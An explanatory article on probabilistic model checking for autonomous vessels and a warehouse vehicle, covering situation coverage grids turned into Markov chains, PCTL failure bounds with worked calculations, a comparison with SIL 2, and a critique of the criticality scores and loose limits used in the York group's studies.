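# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous-vessel controllers: Markov chains of situations and minimum-success requirements

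## How a ship's situations become a Markov chain that can be checked

Probabilistic model checking automatically computes how likely a system is to reach some outcome, such as a breakdown within the next hour, from a mathematical model that includes chance. Engineers have applied it to airbag controllers, wireless protocols, pacemakers and spacecraft designs. More recently, researchers at the University of York have applied it to vehicles that steer themselves, including an autonomous ship, on which software called the controller decides how to keep clear of other traffic.

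Nobody can show that an autonomous ship will never collide, because other crews do unexpected things, sensors miss objects, and a large vessel takes a long time to stop or turn. Its safety requirements therefore tend to be stated as probabilities. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) use the example of a minimum success probability of 0.96. A program can check this requirement only once someone has specified what counts as success, over what period and from what starting point, and has supplied a model from which the probability can be calculated.

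### From the surroundings to a table of probabilities

The model starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. Vázquez and colleagues reduce these conditions for their ship to three features: the density of type-A vessels nearby (none, low or high), the density of type-B vessels nearby (none, low or high), and the shortest time to collision with any neighbour (short or long). A situation is one combination of values. For example, (none, low, short) means no type-A vessels, few type-B vessels, and a possible collision soon. There are 18 combinations, but at least one, a short time to collision with no vessels of either type nearby, is impossible. A table called the situation coverage grid lists all the situations in which engineers are to test the system.

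The three features that define a situation leave out a lot, including bearing, weather and the ship's own speed, so a ferry crossing ahead and a barge coming up astern may well count as the same situation. Vázquez and colleagues simplified deliberately to keep the problem tractable, because each added feature multiplies the number of combinations to test. Adding visibility with three values, for example, would raise that number from 18 to 54.

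The grid, which is a checklist for testers, becomes a model of behaviour when they also record how often each situation leads to another situation or a failure. Suppose a simulated ship is in one situation 1,000 times, and at the next observation it is in a second situation 900 times, still in the first situation 80 times, and in a collision 20 times. The simplest estimates of the transition probabilities are then 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Bayesian methods, which combine the counts with prior knowledge, are the usual alternative. A grid that includes these probabilities is called an augmented situation coverage grid. Vázquez and colleagues define it as a pair (S, δ), where S contains all the situations and listed failures, and δ gives each situation a probability distribution over S. With 18 situations and one kind of failure, δ has 18 rows of 19 entries, or 342 numbers. Many may be zero, but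 the zeros also need evidence from the tests.

Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a discrete-time Markov chain as a set of states, an initial state, a matrix P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and labels that mark states of interest, such as "fail". Each row of the matrix must add up to 1. The augmented grid already contains the rows for the situations but has none for the failures, so Vázquez and colleagues make every failure state a sink state, whose only transition leads back to itself with probability 1. Because a run that has failed can never leave the failure state, the probability that the ship fails at some point in the first 50 steps equals the probability that it is in a failure state at step 50, which is easy to compute. The initial state is the situation the analyst wants to ask about, so Vázquez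 and colleagues generate one chain per situation, all with the same transition probabilities.

The chain has no memory, which matters when applying its results to the ship. The probability of moving from (none, low, short) to a collision is the same whether the ship has just entered that situation or has been in it for ten steps while the gap narrowed. This is doubtful at sea. The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state, for instance by splitting the situation into "short, just now" and "short for some time", which again means more rows and more tests to fill them.

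Each transition in the chain takes one step, and Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that a step does not correspond to any amount of real time. The surroundings need not change during a step either. In the grid that Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) built for a warehouse vehicle in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, the most likely next situation is typically the same one, described as "continue as normal". Fifty steps last a little over eight minutes if testers take an observation every ten seconds, and 50 minutes if they take one every minute. The probabilities in the table will also differ, since more can happen in a minute than in ten seconds.

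### Writing the requirement down

PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, is the language in which requirements on a Markov chain are written. Its formulas concern paths, that is, sequences of states that the chain can run through. The central piece is an operator P. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for one of the main model-checking programs, P takes a bound and, in square brackets, a property that any single path either has or lacks. The general pattern for a minimum is P≥p [ … ], which reads: "the probability that a path from this state has the property in the brackets is at least p." The ship's requirement, with a limit of 50 steps, becomes

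`P≥0.96 [ G≤50 ¬fail ]`

The formula means that, from this state, the probability of staying out of the failure state throughout the next 50 steps is at least 0.96. G stands for "globally", meaning at every step, and ¬ means "not". The bound, 0.96, is the minimum probability required. The horizon, 50, is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold. The check returns true or false.

Often the analyst would like the probability itself. PCTL as the tools implement it has a second form for this purpose:

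`P=? [ F≤50 fail ]`

This one reads: "what is the probability of reaching the failure state within the next 50 steps?" F stands for "eventually", or "future", and the result is a number. The number is usually worth more than the verdict, because success probabilities of 0.959 and 0.60 both violate a minimum of 0.96 while calling for very different responses. (The York group uses the size of the shortfall to rank situations, under the name criticality score.)

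Every path either reaches the failure state within 50 steps or stays out of it for 50 steps, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Requiring a success probability of at least 0.96 is therefore the same as requiring a failure probability of at most 0.04, written `P≤0.04 [ F≤50 fail ]`. The York papers use both kinds of bound. They also use both F≤ and F<, which differ by one step, so F<10 allows only nine transitions.

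### Failure within k steps, worked by hand

We can show the computation for a ship with two situations, Clear (no vessel near) and Close (a vessel near, with little time to react), and one failure state. The probabilities are invented.

| From | to Clear | to Close | to Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Close | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Starting from Clear, the ship can fail within three steps in three ways. It can go to Close and fail on the next step, with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. It can stay Clear for one step and then do the same, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00095. Or it can go to Close, stay there for one step and then fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.00008. The total probability of failing within three steps is therefore 0.00203.

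Listing paths is fine for three steps and hopeless for fifty, since the number of ways to pass through two situations in fifty steps is 2⁵⁰, more than a thousand million million. The way out is to think about the first step only. Wherever it takes the ship, k − 1 steps remain. The probability of failing within k steps is therefore a weighted sum of the probabilities of failing within k − 1 steps, one for each state the ship might go to next, and the weights are the transition probabilities:

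fₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × fₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all states s′.

The calculation starts with the probability of failure set to 1 in the failure state, whatever the number of steps, and to 0 in any other state with no steps left. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* give the same rule in a more general form and show that each round of the calculation multiplies the matrix by a column of numbers.

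With one step left, failure has probability 0 from Clear, which has no direct transition to the failure state, and 0.02 from Close. With two steps left:

- From Clear: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.
- From Close: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0216.

And with three:

- From Clear: 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.0216 = 0.00203, as the list of paths gave.
- From Close: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.0216 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.022628, or about 0.0226.

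Nothing new happens after that. Fifty rounds require a hundred weighted sums, which a spreadsheet can do.

| Steps | Failure from Clear | Failure from Close | Success from Clear | Success from Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0216 | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0226 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 0.0297 | 0.991 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.0194 | 0.0396 | 0.981 | 0.960 |
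| 50 | 0.0493 | 0.0689 | 0.951 | 0.931 |

So `P≥0.96 [ G≤50 ¬fail ]` is false from both situations. The probability falls short by about 0.009 from Clear and 0.029 from Close. A ship in Clear has nothing near it and cannot fail at the next step, but over 50 steps it will probably be in Close two or three times, with a 2% chance of failure at each step there. A test that scored each situation only by the collisions that immediately followed would give Clear a perfect score.

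Random simulation of the chain could also estimate these figures. A thousand runs from Clear would put success at about 0.951, give or take 0.007, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from 0.96 with much confidence. Kwiatkowska and Parker say the main advantage of model checking is that the analysis covers every path and so gives a numerically exact answer.

The computation is exact, but the probabilities in the table may not be. Suppose the 0.02 in the second row came from 20 failures in 1,000 observations of Close. A count like that easily varies by four or five through luck alone. Had the testers seen 15 failures and five more returns to Clear, the same computation would put the probability of success over 50 steps at 0.963 from Clear, which meets the requirement, and at 0.948 from Close, which still doesn't. The model checker proves that success has the computed probability only if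 the transition probabilities are correct and really don't depend on the past.

### Why the requirement needs a horizon

The table shows that the probability of success falls as the number of steps increases. Starting from Clear, the invented ship meets the 0.96 minimum over 40 steps but not over 41. Starting from Close, it meets the minimum over 20 steps but not over 21. From Clear, the probability drops to about 0.60 over 500 steps and about 0.006 over 5,000. A success probability of 0.96 is therefore meaningful for this ship only when the number of steps is specified.

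It is tempting to drop the limit and require that the ship simply never fail, `P≥0.96 [ G ¬fail ]`. The probability of that can be found without any stepping. Write x for the probability of ever failing from Clear and y for the same from Close. The weighted-sum rule still holds, with no countdown in it:

x = 0.95x + 0.05y
y = 0.90x + 0.08y + 0.02

The first line gives x = y, and the second then gives x = y = 1. The ship therefore eventually fails with probability 1, and success without a time limit has probability 0. Starting from Clear, the ship fails after 970 steps on average.

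This result depends little on the particular numbers. The chance of failing within two steps is 0.001 from Clear and larger from Close, so each further pair of steps carries a risk of at least 0.001 wherever the ship is. The chance of surviving n such pairs is therefore at most 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same argument works for any finite chain in which the failure state can be reached from every situation and is the only state that the chain never leaves. The probability of never failing is then zero however good the controller is, although a superb controller may run a million times longer than a terrible one before it fails.

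Proma and colleagues introduce PCTL with an unbounded query about the probability that their vehicle hits a static obstacle. For their results, they had to use a finite horizon because, on their chain, the unbounded probability of failure would have been 1 from every situation and could not have been used to compare them.

The chain can also model a voyage that ends if it has another sink state, Arrived. The ship moves from Clear to Arrived with probability 0.01, and its probability of staying in Clear drops from 0.95 to 0.94. The ship now eventually either arrives or fails, and the equations give a probability of arriving of about 0.90 from Clear and 0.88 from Close, with no step limit. This might be the better model for a ferry with a fixed route. Vázquez and colleagues' augmented grid contains only situations and failures, with no state for a completed voyage, so the step limit has to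 represent the voyage's end.

The choice of horizon depends on how the ship operates, so a tool cannot make it. Fifty steps should correspond to a meaningful period of operation, perhaps one passage through a busy strait or the time until a human operator next reviews the situation. Unless the duration of a step is stated, the guarantee does not cover a definite length of time.

### Where the method came from

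The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that the inventors wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. These algorithms make some choices at random, for example so that two computers that keep blocking each other will eventually stop. Such programs were hard to reason about, especially when several ran at once. The early methods mostly dealt with events of probability exactly 0 or 1. PCTL, which allows any probability bound between 0 and 1, followed in the early 1990s, partly to analyse the performance and reliability of computer networks. Minimum-success requirements for ships descend fairly directly from this work.

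Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, say that work on their tool of the same name began at Birmingham in 1998 and that its first public release was in 2001. They count more than 400 case studies since. Early on, the tool exposed an error in a published pen-and-paper analysis of a scheme for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The York group used PRISM for its ship. PRISM 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. Another mature tool, Storm (2026), reached version 1.13.0 in May. That release added step-limited checking of Markov chains whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, which is useful when a probability estimated at 0.02 might really be 0.015.

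Everything so far has concerned verification, which checks a controller that already exists. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) also describe strategy synthesis, in which the modeller leaves the controller's decisions open and the program looks for the decisions that make success most likely. The model is then a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices added. Research on robots has moved noticeably towards synthesis.

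Checking a fixed controller and synthesizing a new one need different data. The Markov chain of a fixed controller has no entries for actions such as "turn to starboard" or "slow down". Its transition probabilities combine the effects of the controller's behavior with those of other vessels' behavior. For example, the 0.90 from Close to Clear covers both the times the ship gave way and the times the other vessel did. These probabilities are comparatively easy to obtain, because testers only have to watch and count, but they describe only that controller in that traffic. If an engineer rewrites the avoidance software after seeing 0.931, the new controller needs new tests, at least in every situation where it behaves differently. For synthesis, testers must learn what follows from each available action in each situation, including actions that the present controller never takes.

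## A warehouse vehicle with twelve situations

Vázquez and colleagues describe their work on the ship model as building on a smaller model, which Proma and colleagues presented in October 2025 at an IEEE conference on vehicular electronics and safety. The smaller model describes a driverless vehicle that patrols a warehouse. The vehicle visits places in separate rooms, with automatic doors that open as it approaches, and on the way it can meet shelving, people, and other vehicles that fetch and deliver goods. The model has only twelve situations, so readers can follow the whole method from the first list of conditions to the final probabilities.

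### Why test by situation

The grid of situations is a decade older than the warehouse study. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) introduces it with the example of a courier robot. When cars pile up ahead, the robot swerves off the road to brake on the grass and stop just short of a group of children. But the grass is covered in snow, so the brakes don't hold and the robot slides towards the children.

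Testing against requirements could easily miss this. If nobody thought of snow when writing the requirements, a robot that meets them all passes. Running every line of the software at least once doesn't help either, because there may be no line that deals with snow. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest listing the conditions outside the robot, combining them, and measuring what share of the combinations the tests have reached. They call this share situation coverage.

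Alexander and colleagues use a driverless car as their worked example. Roads from the four compass directions can form 15 junction shapes, including dead ends, and the car can meet four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, lorry, pedestrian), which makes 60 combinations to test. Under the stricter version of the rule, a tester counts a lorry at a T-junction as covered only after the car has had to deal with one there. To judge each run, the tester needs only very general requirements, such as not hitting anyone, so a run can reveal that a detailed requirement is wrong. They expect this to be the main advantage over testing against requirements.

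A tick is informative only to the extent that the car behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all the cases that share the box. Suppose the car misjudges how far a turning lorry swings out, but this causes a collision only when the lorry comes from the north and the car from the east. The boxes don't record directions, so a tester could tick all 60 without seeing the collision. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using situation coverage only alongside other measures.

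So far there is little evidence that favouring little-used conditions in testing finds more faults. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, planted three faults in the vision software of a simulated car. One fault raised the confidence threshold for detecting another car from 0.70 to 0.80. They expected the directed tests to beat random tests on faults this subtle, but random testing did at least as well. Two earlier York studies had also found no significant advantage, although the directed tests did reach more of the situations in the same computing time. That broader coverage is useful for a Markov chain even if it finds no more faults, because an untested situation leaves an empty row in the table.

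### From the warehouse to the chain

Proma and colleagues divide their method into seven stages. They begin with the operational design domain, which they draw as a tree. One branch holds the objects in the warehouse, split into static and moving ones, and the moving ones split again into people and other vehicles. In the second stage they pick four features from the tree and give each the value yes or no:

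- Is the vehicle passing through a door?
- Is there a static obstacle in its path?
- Is a human present?
- Is another vehicle present?

Four such features give 2⁴ = 16 situations, numbered from s1, where every answer is no, to s16, where every answer is yes.

The third stage takes safety requirements from a hazard analysis. The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from static objects and another from moving ones. The second distance must allow a full stop even if the vehicle and the object are heading towards each other at top speed. Both distances appear only as symbols. The vehicle must also slow down in narrow passages such as doorways.

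Testers then run or simulate the vehicle in the situations and log its path, its decisions, and any violation of the requirements. In the fifth stage, transition probabilities from the logs turn the grid into an augmented grid, and in the sixth, a program generates the Markov chain. All failures lead to a single failure state, so the chain does not separate collisions with a person from other failures. Proma and colleagues note that a modeller could easily add separate failure states.

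These are the rows for the first three situations:

| From | Stays the same | Moves to another situation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: nothing nearby | 0.85 | s2 (another vehicle appears) 0.05; s3 (a human appears) 0.03; s9 (door) 0.06 | 0.01 |
| s2: another vehicle | 0.85 | s1 (the other vehicle has gone) 0.05; s4 (a human appears) 0.003; s6 (an obstacle appears) 0.001; s10 (door) 0.02 | 0.076 |
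| s3: a human | 0.80 | s1 (the human has gone) 0.05; s4 (another vehicle appears) 0.03; s7 (an obstacle appears) 0.03; s11 (door) 0.02 | 0.07 |

As with the ship, the probabilities depend on the surroundings as well as the controller. The 0.03 chance that a human appears, for example, depends on how many people work in the warehouse. Coverage tests can therefore supply only some of the table's entries. A tester can measure how often the vehicle fails near a human by putting one in the aisle as many times as necessary, but cannot measure how often humans appear this way, because the tester is deciding that. The probabilities of entering a situation have to come from ordinary operation or from a simulation that reproduces it faithfully.

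### The ranking

In the last stage, PRISM computes the probability of failing within nine transitions from each starting situation, using the query `P=? [ F<10 "fail" ]`. Twelve of the 16 situations remain at this point.

| Starting situation | Present | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | other vehicle | 0.439 |
| s6 | obstacle, other vehicle | 0.418 |
| s3 | human | 0.370 |
| s10 | door, other vehicle | 0.365 |
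| s11 | door, human | 0.291 |
| s5 | obstacle | 0.276 |
| s9 | door | 0.232 |
| s4 | human, other vehicle | 0.220 |
| s1 | nothing | 0.201 |
| s12 | door, human, other vehicle | 0.180 |
| s7 | obstacle, human | 0.163 |
| s8 | obstacle, human, other vehicle | 0.112 |

Proma and colleagues set no minimum success probability, so the table ranks the situations but doesn't pass or fail them. If they had used the ship example's minimum of 0.96, all twelve situations would have missed it, even over nine steps. The best, s8, would have a criticality score of about 0.07.

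Like the invented ship in Clear, the vehicle in s1 runs most of its risk in the situations that come later. Its one-step risk is 0.01, and nine steps at that risk would add up to a failure probability of only 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086. The computed value is more than twice that. The probability that it fails before it has ever left s1 is

0.01 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85⁸) ≈ 0.051.

The other 0.15 comes from runs in which the vehicle moved to another situation before failing. At each step it has a 5% chance of meeting another vehicle and entering s2, where the one-step risk is 0.076. Runs that leave s1 for s2 account for about 0.07 of the 0.15, and runs that leave for s3 or s9 account for about 0.08. For s2, by contrast, about 0.39 of the 0.439 risk comes from runs that fail before the situation changes. An engineer who wants to make the empty aisle safer should therefore work mainly on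 how the vehicle behaves after it leaves that situation.

The bottom of the table is harder to explain. The most crowded situation, with an obstacle, a human and another vehicle, ranks safest, safer even than an empty aisle. Adding a human halves the probability of failure in s2, from 0.439 to 0.220, and cuts it from 0.418 to 0.112 in s6, but nearly doubles it in the empty aisle.

The pattern may be real, perhaps because the vehicle slows to a crawl when its sensors detect several things at once, or because people step out of its way. It could also be chance, given how little data there is. A situation that fails one time in 20 has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 20 observations. Proma and colleagues don't discuss the pattern. In a real project, it would be a reason to go back to the logs before concluding that crowds are safe.

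### Did anyone measure these probabilities?

Proma and colleagues write that the probabilities come from system tests, but they don't report how many tests they ran, which vehicle or simulator they used, or how long a step lasts. They call the case a preliminary assessment that illustrates the approach and list automatic estimation of the transition probabilities as future work.

The probabilities also look chosen rather than measured. An obstacle has a 0.03 chance of appearing when a human is present, a 0.001 chance when another vehicle is present, and no chance when the aisle is empty. If the row for s2 consisted of plain frequencies, it would need about 1,000 observed steps, 76 of them ending in failure. A vehicle that failed that often would soon be taken out of service in a working warehouse, unless most of the failures were minor breaches of the distance rule.

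Proma and colleagues "assume" that the four missing situations did not occur in testing, though a test log would show whether they had. It therefore seems safest to treat the whole table as illustrative, and its ranking as no evidence of how real vehicles behave near doors or people.

In *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), some of the same researchers ran tests on a grid of this kind, flying a simulated drone through a mine reconstructed from laser scans. Five features with two values each, including darkness and whether the route turned a corner, gave 32 situations. In total darkness the drone got round a corner and then hit a bar, and the software logged the place and time. When the researchers delayed its detection of people by three seconds, it didn't slow down for a person. They didn't estimate transition probabilities from these flights, so they had no Markov chain to check.

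### The four missing situations

In the warehouse study, Proma and colleagues remove from the grid any situation that never occurs in testing. This removes s13 to s16, which are exactly the combinations of a door with a static obstacle. These four are awkward to lose because a doorway leaves the least room to steer round anything, and the hazard analysis had already given doorways their own requirement. It is also not unusual for a pallet to be left in a doorway. They acknowledge that the rule can discard situations that are rare but critical to safety.

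Dropping a situation also changes the remaining rows. Each row must add up to 1, so the unseen situation's probability is spread over the situations that testers saw. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the same effect for any estimate based on simple counts, and uses the standard term "missing mass" for the total probability of things not yet observed.

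An invented example shows how much this can matter. At each step, a vehicle at an open doorway stays in that situation with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and finds the doorway blocked with probability 0.01. When the doorway is blocked, the vehicle fails at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise finds the doorway open again. The weighted-sum rule gives a probability of 0.122 that a vehicle starting at the open doorway fails within nine steps.

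If testers watch the open doorway for 100 steps, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they never see it blocked. In that case, if they estimate the direct failure risk correctly, they will record 0.99 for "nothing changes" and 0.01 for failure, and the model checker will return a failure probability of 0.086. If the maximum allowed is 0.10, the vehicle passes the check, although its true failure probability is above the limit.

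The result can also look worse than the truth if testers miss a situation that is safer than the rest, as s8 is in the warehouse table. But the situations testers miss are unlikely to be a fair sample, because designers have had less practice with them too.

*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) offers some evidence that random tests often miss the conditions that expose faults. Proma put five faults, one at a time, into the flight software of a simulated mine drone. Each version flew ten times in random conditions and ten times in conditions that a set of expert rules scored as risky, such as dark, narrow tunnels. The random flights exposed the fault in 12 of 50 runs and the targeted flights in 48 of 50. One fault never showed up in the random flights. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of targeted tests, since Proma doesn't report how often the drone fails in the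 risky conditions with its original software. Still, flights through wide, well-lit tunnels evidently reveal little about how the drone behaves in dark, narrow ones.

The rule can't be defended on the grounds that a situation which never turns up in testing must be too improbable to worry about. Alexander and colleagues argued in 2015 that testers' estimates of how often situations occur will always be somewhat wrong, so testers need a wide margin before they dismiss any situation. With a safety target of one in a million, they suggest, a situation might have to look as rare as one in a hundred million. Counting test runs in a warehouse cannot show that a situation is that rare.

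A more cautious rule would keep the untested situations in the chain and treat entering one as a failure. In the doorway example, this raises the one-step risk to 0.02 and the nine-step risk to 0.166. The nine-step figure is too pessimistic, but it no longer understates the true value of 0.122.

To apply this rule, the modeller needs to estimate how often the vehicle would enter a situation that nobody has seen. The classic method, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of situations that occurred exactly once. If four situations were seen only once in 500 separate visits, the estimated chance that the next visit is to an unseen situation is 4/500, or 0.008. The method assumes independent observations, so counting steps instead of visits would be a mistake, because most steps repeat the previous situation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to all situations seen fewer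 than a chosen number of times. This suits a Markov chain, because a row based on three visits is not much better than a missing one.

### How far the numbers are from SIL 2

Proma and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 (misprinted as 61058) when explaining why the vehicle's minimum distances need a certain level of confidence. The standard covers electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the next edition in early 2027.

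The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The study refers to SIL 2. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that a level always applies to a particular safety function, such as stopping when a person comes too close, and never to a whole system. The numerical requirement for a level depends on how often the function has to act.

| Figure | Unit | Value |
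|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle, s1 | failures per step | 0.01 |
| Warehouse vehicle, s1 | failures per nine steps | 0.201 |
| SIL 2, function needed less than once a year | failures per demand | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 2, function needed more often, or all the time | dangerous failures per hour | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |

A warehouse vehicle has to avoid things all day, so the hourly figure is the relevant one. The vehicle's 0.01 in s1 does not put it on the edge of SIL 2, because the 0.01 in the standard is the probability that a function fails when needed, and it applies to functions needed less than once a year.

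Converting the vehicle's risk to an hourly figure requires the length of a step, which the study doesn't specify. If a step lasts ten seconds, there are 360 in an hour, and the one-step risk of 0.01 in s1, the lowest of the three rows above, comes to 3.6 failures an hour. This is 3.6 million times the upper limit for SIL 2. A step would have to last 10,000 hours, more than a year, for the risk to equal that limit.

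Even in the same units, the two numbers measure different events. If a person steps out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead, the vehicle may hit them even though its emergency stop works perfectly, and this counts as a failure in the chain. If the person detector breaks down while the aisle is empty, that is a dangerous failure under the standard, but it doesn't count as one in the chain unless someone walks in. To compare the vehicle with SIL 2, Proma and colleagues would need a model of the safety function itself, including whether it is working when the vehicle needs it.

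They would also need more than a model because, as Lundteigen points out, the calculated failure figures don't account for every type of failure. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for hardware design, software development, tools and procedures, which become stricter at each higher level.

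## An autonomous ship checked against failure bounds

Proma and colleagues ranked the situations in their warehouse but set no limit for the vehicle to meet. Vázquez and colleagues adapted the method to a ship as SAVE (Situation-Aware Verification and control synthEsis), adding limits and a score for how badly a situation violates them. Before the ship sails, engineers use the scores to find the worst situations and revise the controller until every situation meets the limits. At sea, the software recomputes the scores from fresh data and changes the ship's behaviour if the current situation violates a limit.

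### Two failures and two limits

The ship sails among two types of crewed vessel, A and B, which differ in size and speed. The model uses the 18 situations described earlier, with one chain for each starting situation. Vázquez and colleagues monitor two failures. The first, f1, means that the ship has too little time left to avoid a collision. The second, f2, is a near-collision, in which the distance to another vessel has shrunk to almost nothing. The requirements are:

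`P<0.99 [ F≤50 f1 ]`
`P<0.95 [ F≤50 f2 ]`

From any starting situation, the probability of f1 within 50 steps must be below 0.99, and the probability of f2 must be below 0.95.

Vázquez and colleagues describe the horizon as the next 50 situations in the requirements but as 50 timesteps in an example, and these could be very different lengths of time. If the chain takes a step only when the situation changes, 50 steps might take an afternoon on open water and a few minutes in a harbour entrance.

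Every failure is a sink state, so if f1 and f2 are separate states, a run that reaches f1 can never go on to f2. A ship that runs out of time to react and then nearly hits another vessel would count only under f1, and the computed probability of a near-collision would be too low. The two probabilities from any one starting situation also couldn't add up to more than 1, so no situation could break both limits.

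Yet Vázquez and colleagues report trials in which the ship broke both. They may have used a third failure state for runs in which both failures occur at once, which they say can happen at high speed, or the two violations may have come from different starting situations. They don't say which. A modeller can avoid the problem by checking each failure on its own chain, where only that failure is a sink state and the other is an ordinary situation.

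### How the score works

A situation's criticality score is the amount by which its computed probability misses the bound, or zero if the bound is met. Vázquez and colleagues use a minimum success probability of 0.96 as an example. A situation with a success probability of 0.85 then scores 0.96 − 0.85 = 0.11, and one with 0.94 scores 0.02. Both break the requirement, but the first should clearly take priority. For a limit on failure, the score is the probability minus the bound, so a situation with a 0.97 probability of f2 scores 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02.

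Very different ships can therefore get the same score. Both examples score 0.02, but the first ship fails in 6% of runs and the second nearly collides in 97% of them.

### What the limits allow

The limits in the experiment are extremely loose. A ship can nearly hit another vessel in 94 of every 100 runs of 50 steps and still meet the f2 requirement.

We can convert each limit to a constant risk per step. If the ship fails with probability h at every step, it survives 50 steps with probability (1 − h)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to the required success probability gives the upper limit on h. For f2, the survival probability must exceed 0.05, so h must be less than 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

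| Requirement over 50 steps | Largest constant risk per step | Average steps to failure at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success at least 0.96 | 0.08% | 1,225 |
| f2 below 0.95 | 5.8% | 17 |
| f1 below 0.99 | 8.8% | 11 |

The f2 limit allows about 70 times as much risk per step as the 0.96 requirement in the example. If a step lasts one minute, a ship at the f2 limit has a near-collision every 17 minutes on average. (Even the 0.96 requirement would allow a failure roughly every 20 hours, which no shipowner would accept if the failure were a collision.)

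The invented ship from the first section shows that such a limit can miss very unsafe software. The ship moves from Clear to Close with probability 0.05 at each step. Suppose its avoidance software is so bad that every visit to Close ends in a near-collision at the next step. Starting from Clear, the ship has a near-collision within 50 steps unless it stays in Clear for the first 49, so the probability is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.92. This is below 0.95, so Clear gets a score of zero. The check would find the problem only once the ship was in Close.

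Vázquez and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.99 and 0.95. They may have chosen these limits to suit the chains they timed, in which every situation can lead to every other situation and to failure. If each situation were equally likely to lead to any of 18 situations or to failure, the risk of failure would be 1/19, or 5.3%, per step, and the ship would fail within 50 steps with probability 0.93. Nearly every chain of this kind would exceed a limit of 0.04, whereas some would meet a limit of 0.95 and others would exceed it, which is convenient for testing a method. Neither limit indicates what would be safe at sea.

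### Why the worst scores look alike

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the score is at most 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for f1 and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for f2. Vázquez and colleagues report scores close to these maximums. Their f2 scores range from 0.03482 to 0.04999, which correspond to near-collision probabilities of about 0.985 and 0.99999. The only score they report for a violation of f1 alone is 0.00998, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.99998.

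The ship is almost certain to have a near-collision within 50 steps. Its score of 0.04999 is close to the worst possible, although it might look like a narrow miss. The next table gives the scores for several constant risks per step.

| Risk per step | Failure within 50 steps | Score if failure must be below 0.95 | Score if success must be at least 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39499 | 0 | 0.35499 |
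| 5% | 0.92306 | 0 | 0.88306 |
| 10% | 0.99485 | 0.04485 | 0.95485 |
| 20% | 0.99999 | 0.04999 | 0.95999 |
| 40% | 1.00000 | 0.05000 | 0.96000 |

Doubling the risk from 20% to 40% raises the f2 score by only about 0.00001, so a small error in the transition probabilities could reverse the order of two such situations. A stricter limit helps only with milder risks. Under the 0.96 requirement, risks of 1% and 5% get clearly different scores, but 20% and 40% still look the same because a ship at either risk is almost sure to fail long before step 50.

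Over a shorter horizon of five steps, per-step risks of 10%, 20% and 40% give distinct failure probabilities of 0.41, 0.67 and 0.92. An engineer could therefore check the requirement over 50 steps, then rank the situations that violate it by their failure probabilities over five steps.

The scores for f1 and f2 are also hard to compare with each other. A ship certain to run out of time to react scores 0.01 on f1, the same as a ship with a 0.96 probability of a near-collision scores on f2. Vázquez and colleagues mention that scores on different scales may need normalising but treat this as outside the scope of their paper. Dividing each score by its ceiling would put both on a scale from 0 to 1, but it would not distinguish the 20% ship from the 40% one.

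### Finding the paths to failure

To decide what to change, an engineer needs to know which transitions account for the risk, and even a well-chosen score doesn't show this. For example, most of the risk in the warehouse's empty aisle came from situations that the vehicle entered later, but a score for the aisle would not reveal that.

In ordinary model checking, which doesn't use probabilities, one path to a bad state is enough to disprove a requirement that the system never reach such a state. This path is called a counterexample, and an engineer can read it like a log. Disproving a limit on the probability of failure usually takes more than one path, because each path is too improbable to exceed the limit on its own. The counterexample is then a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

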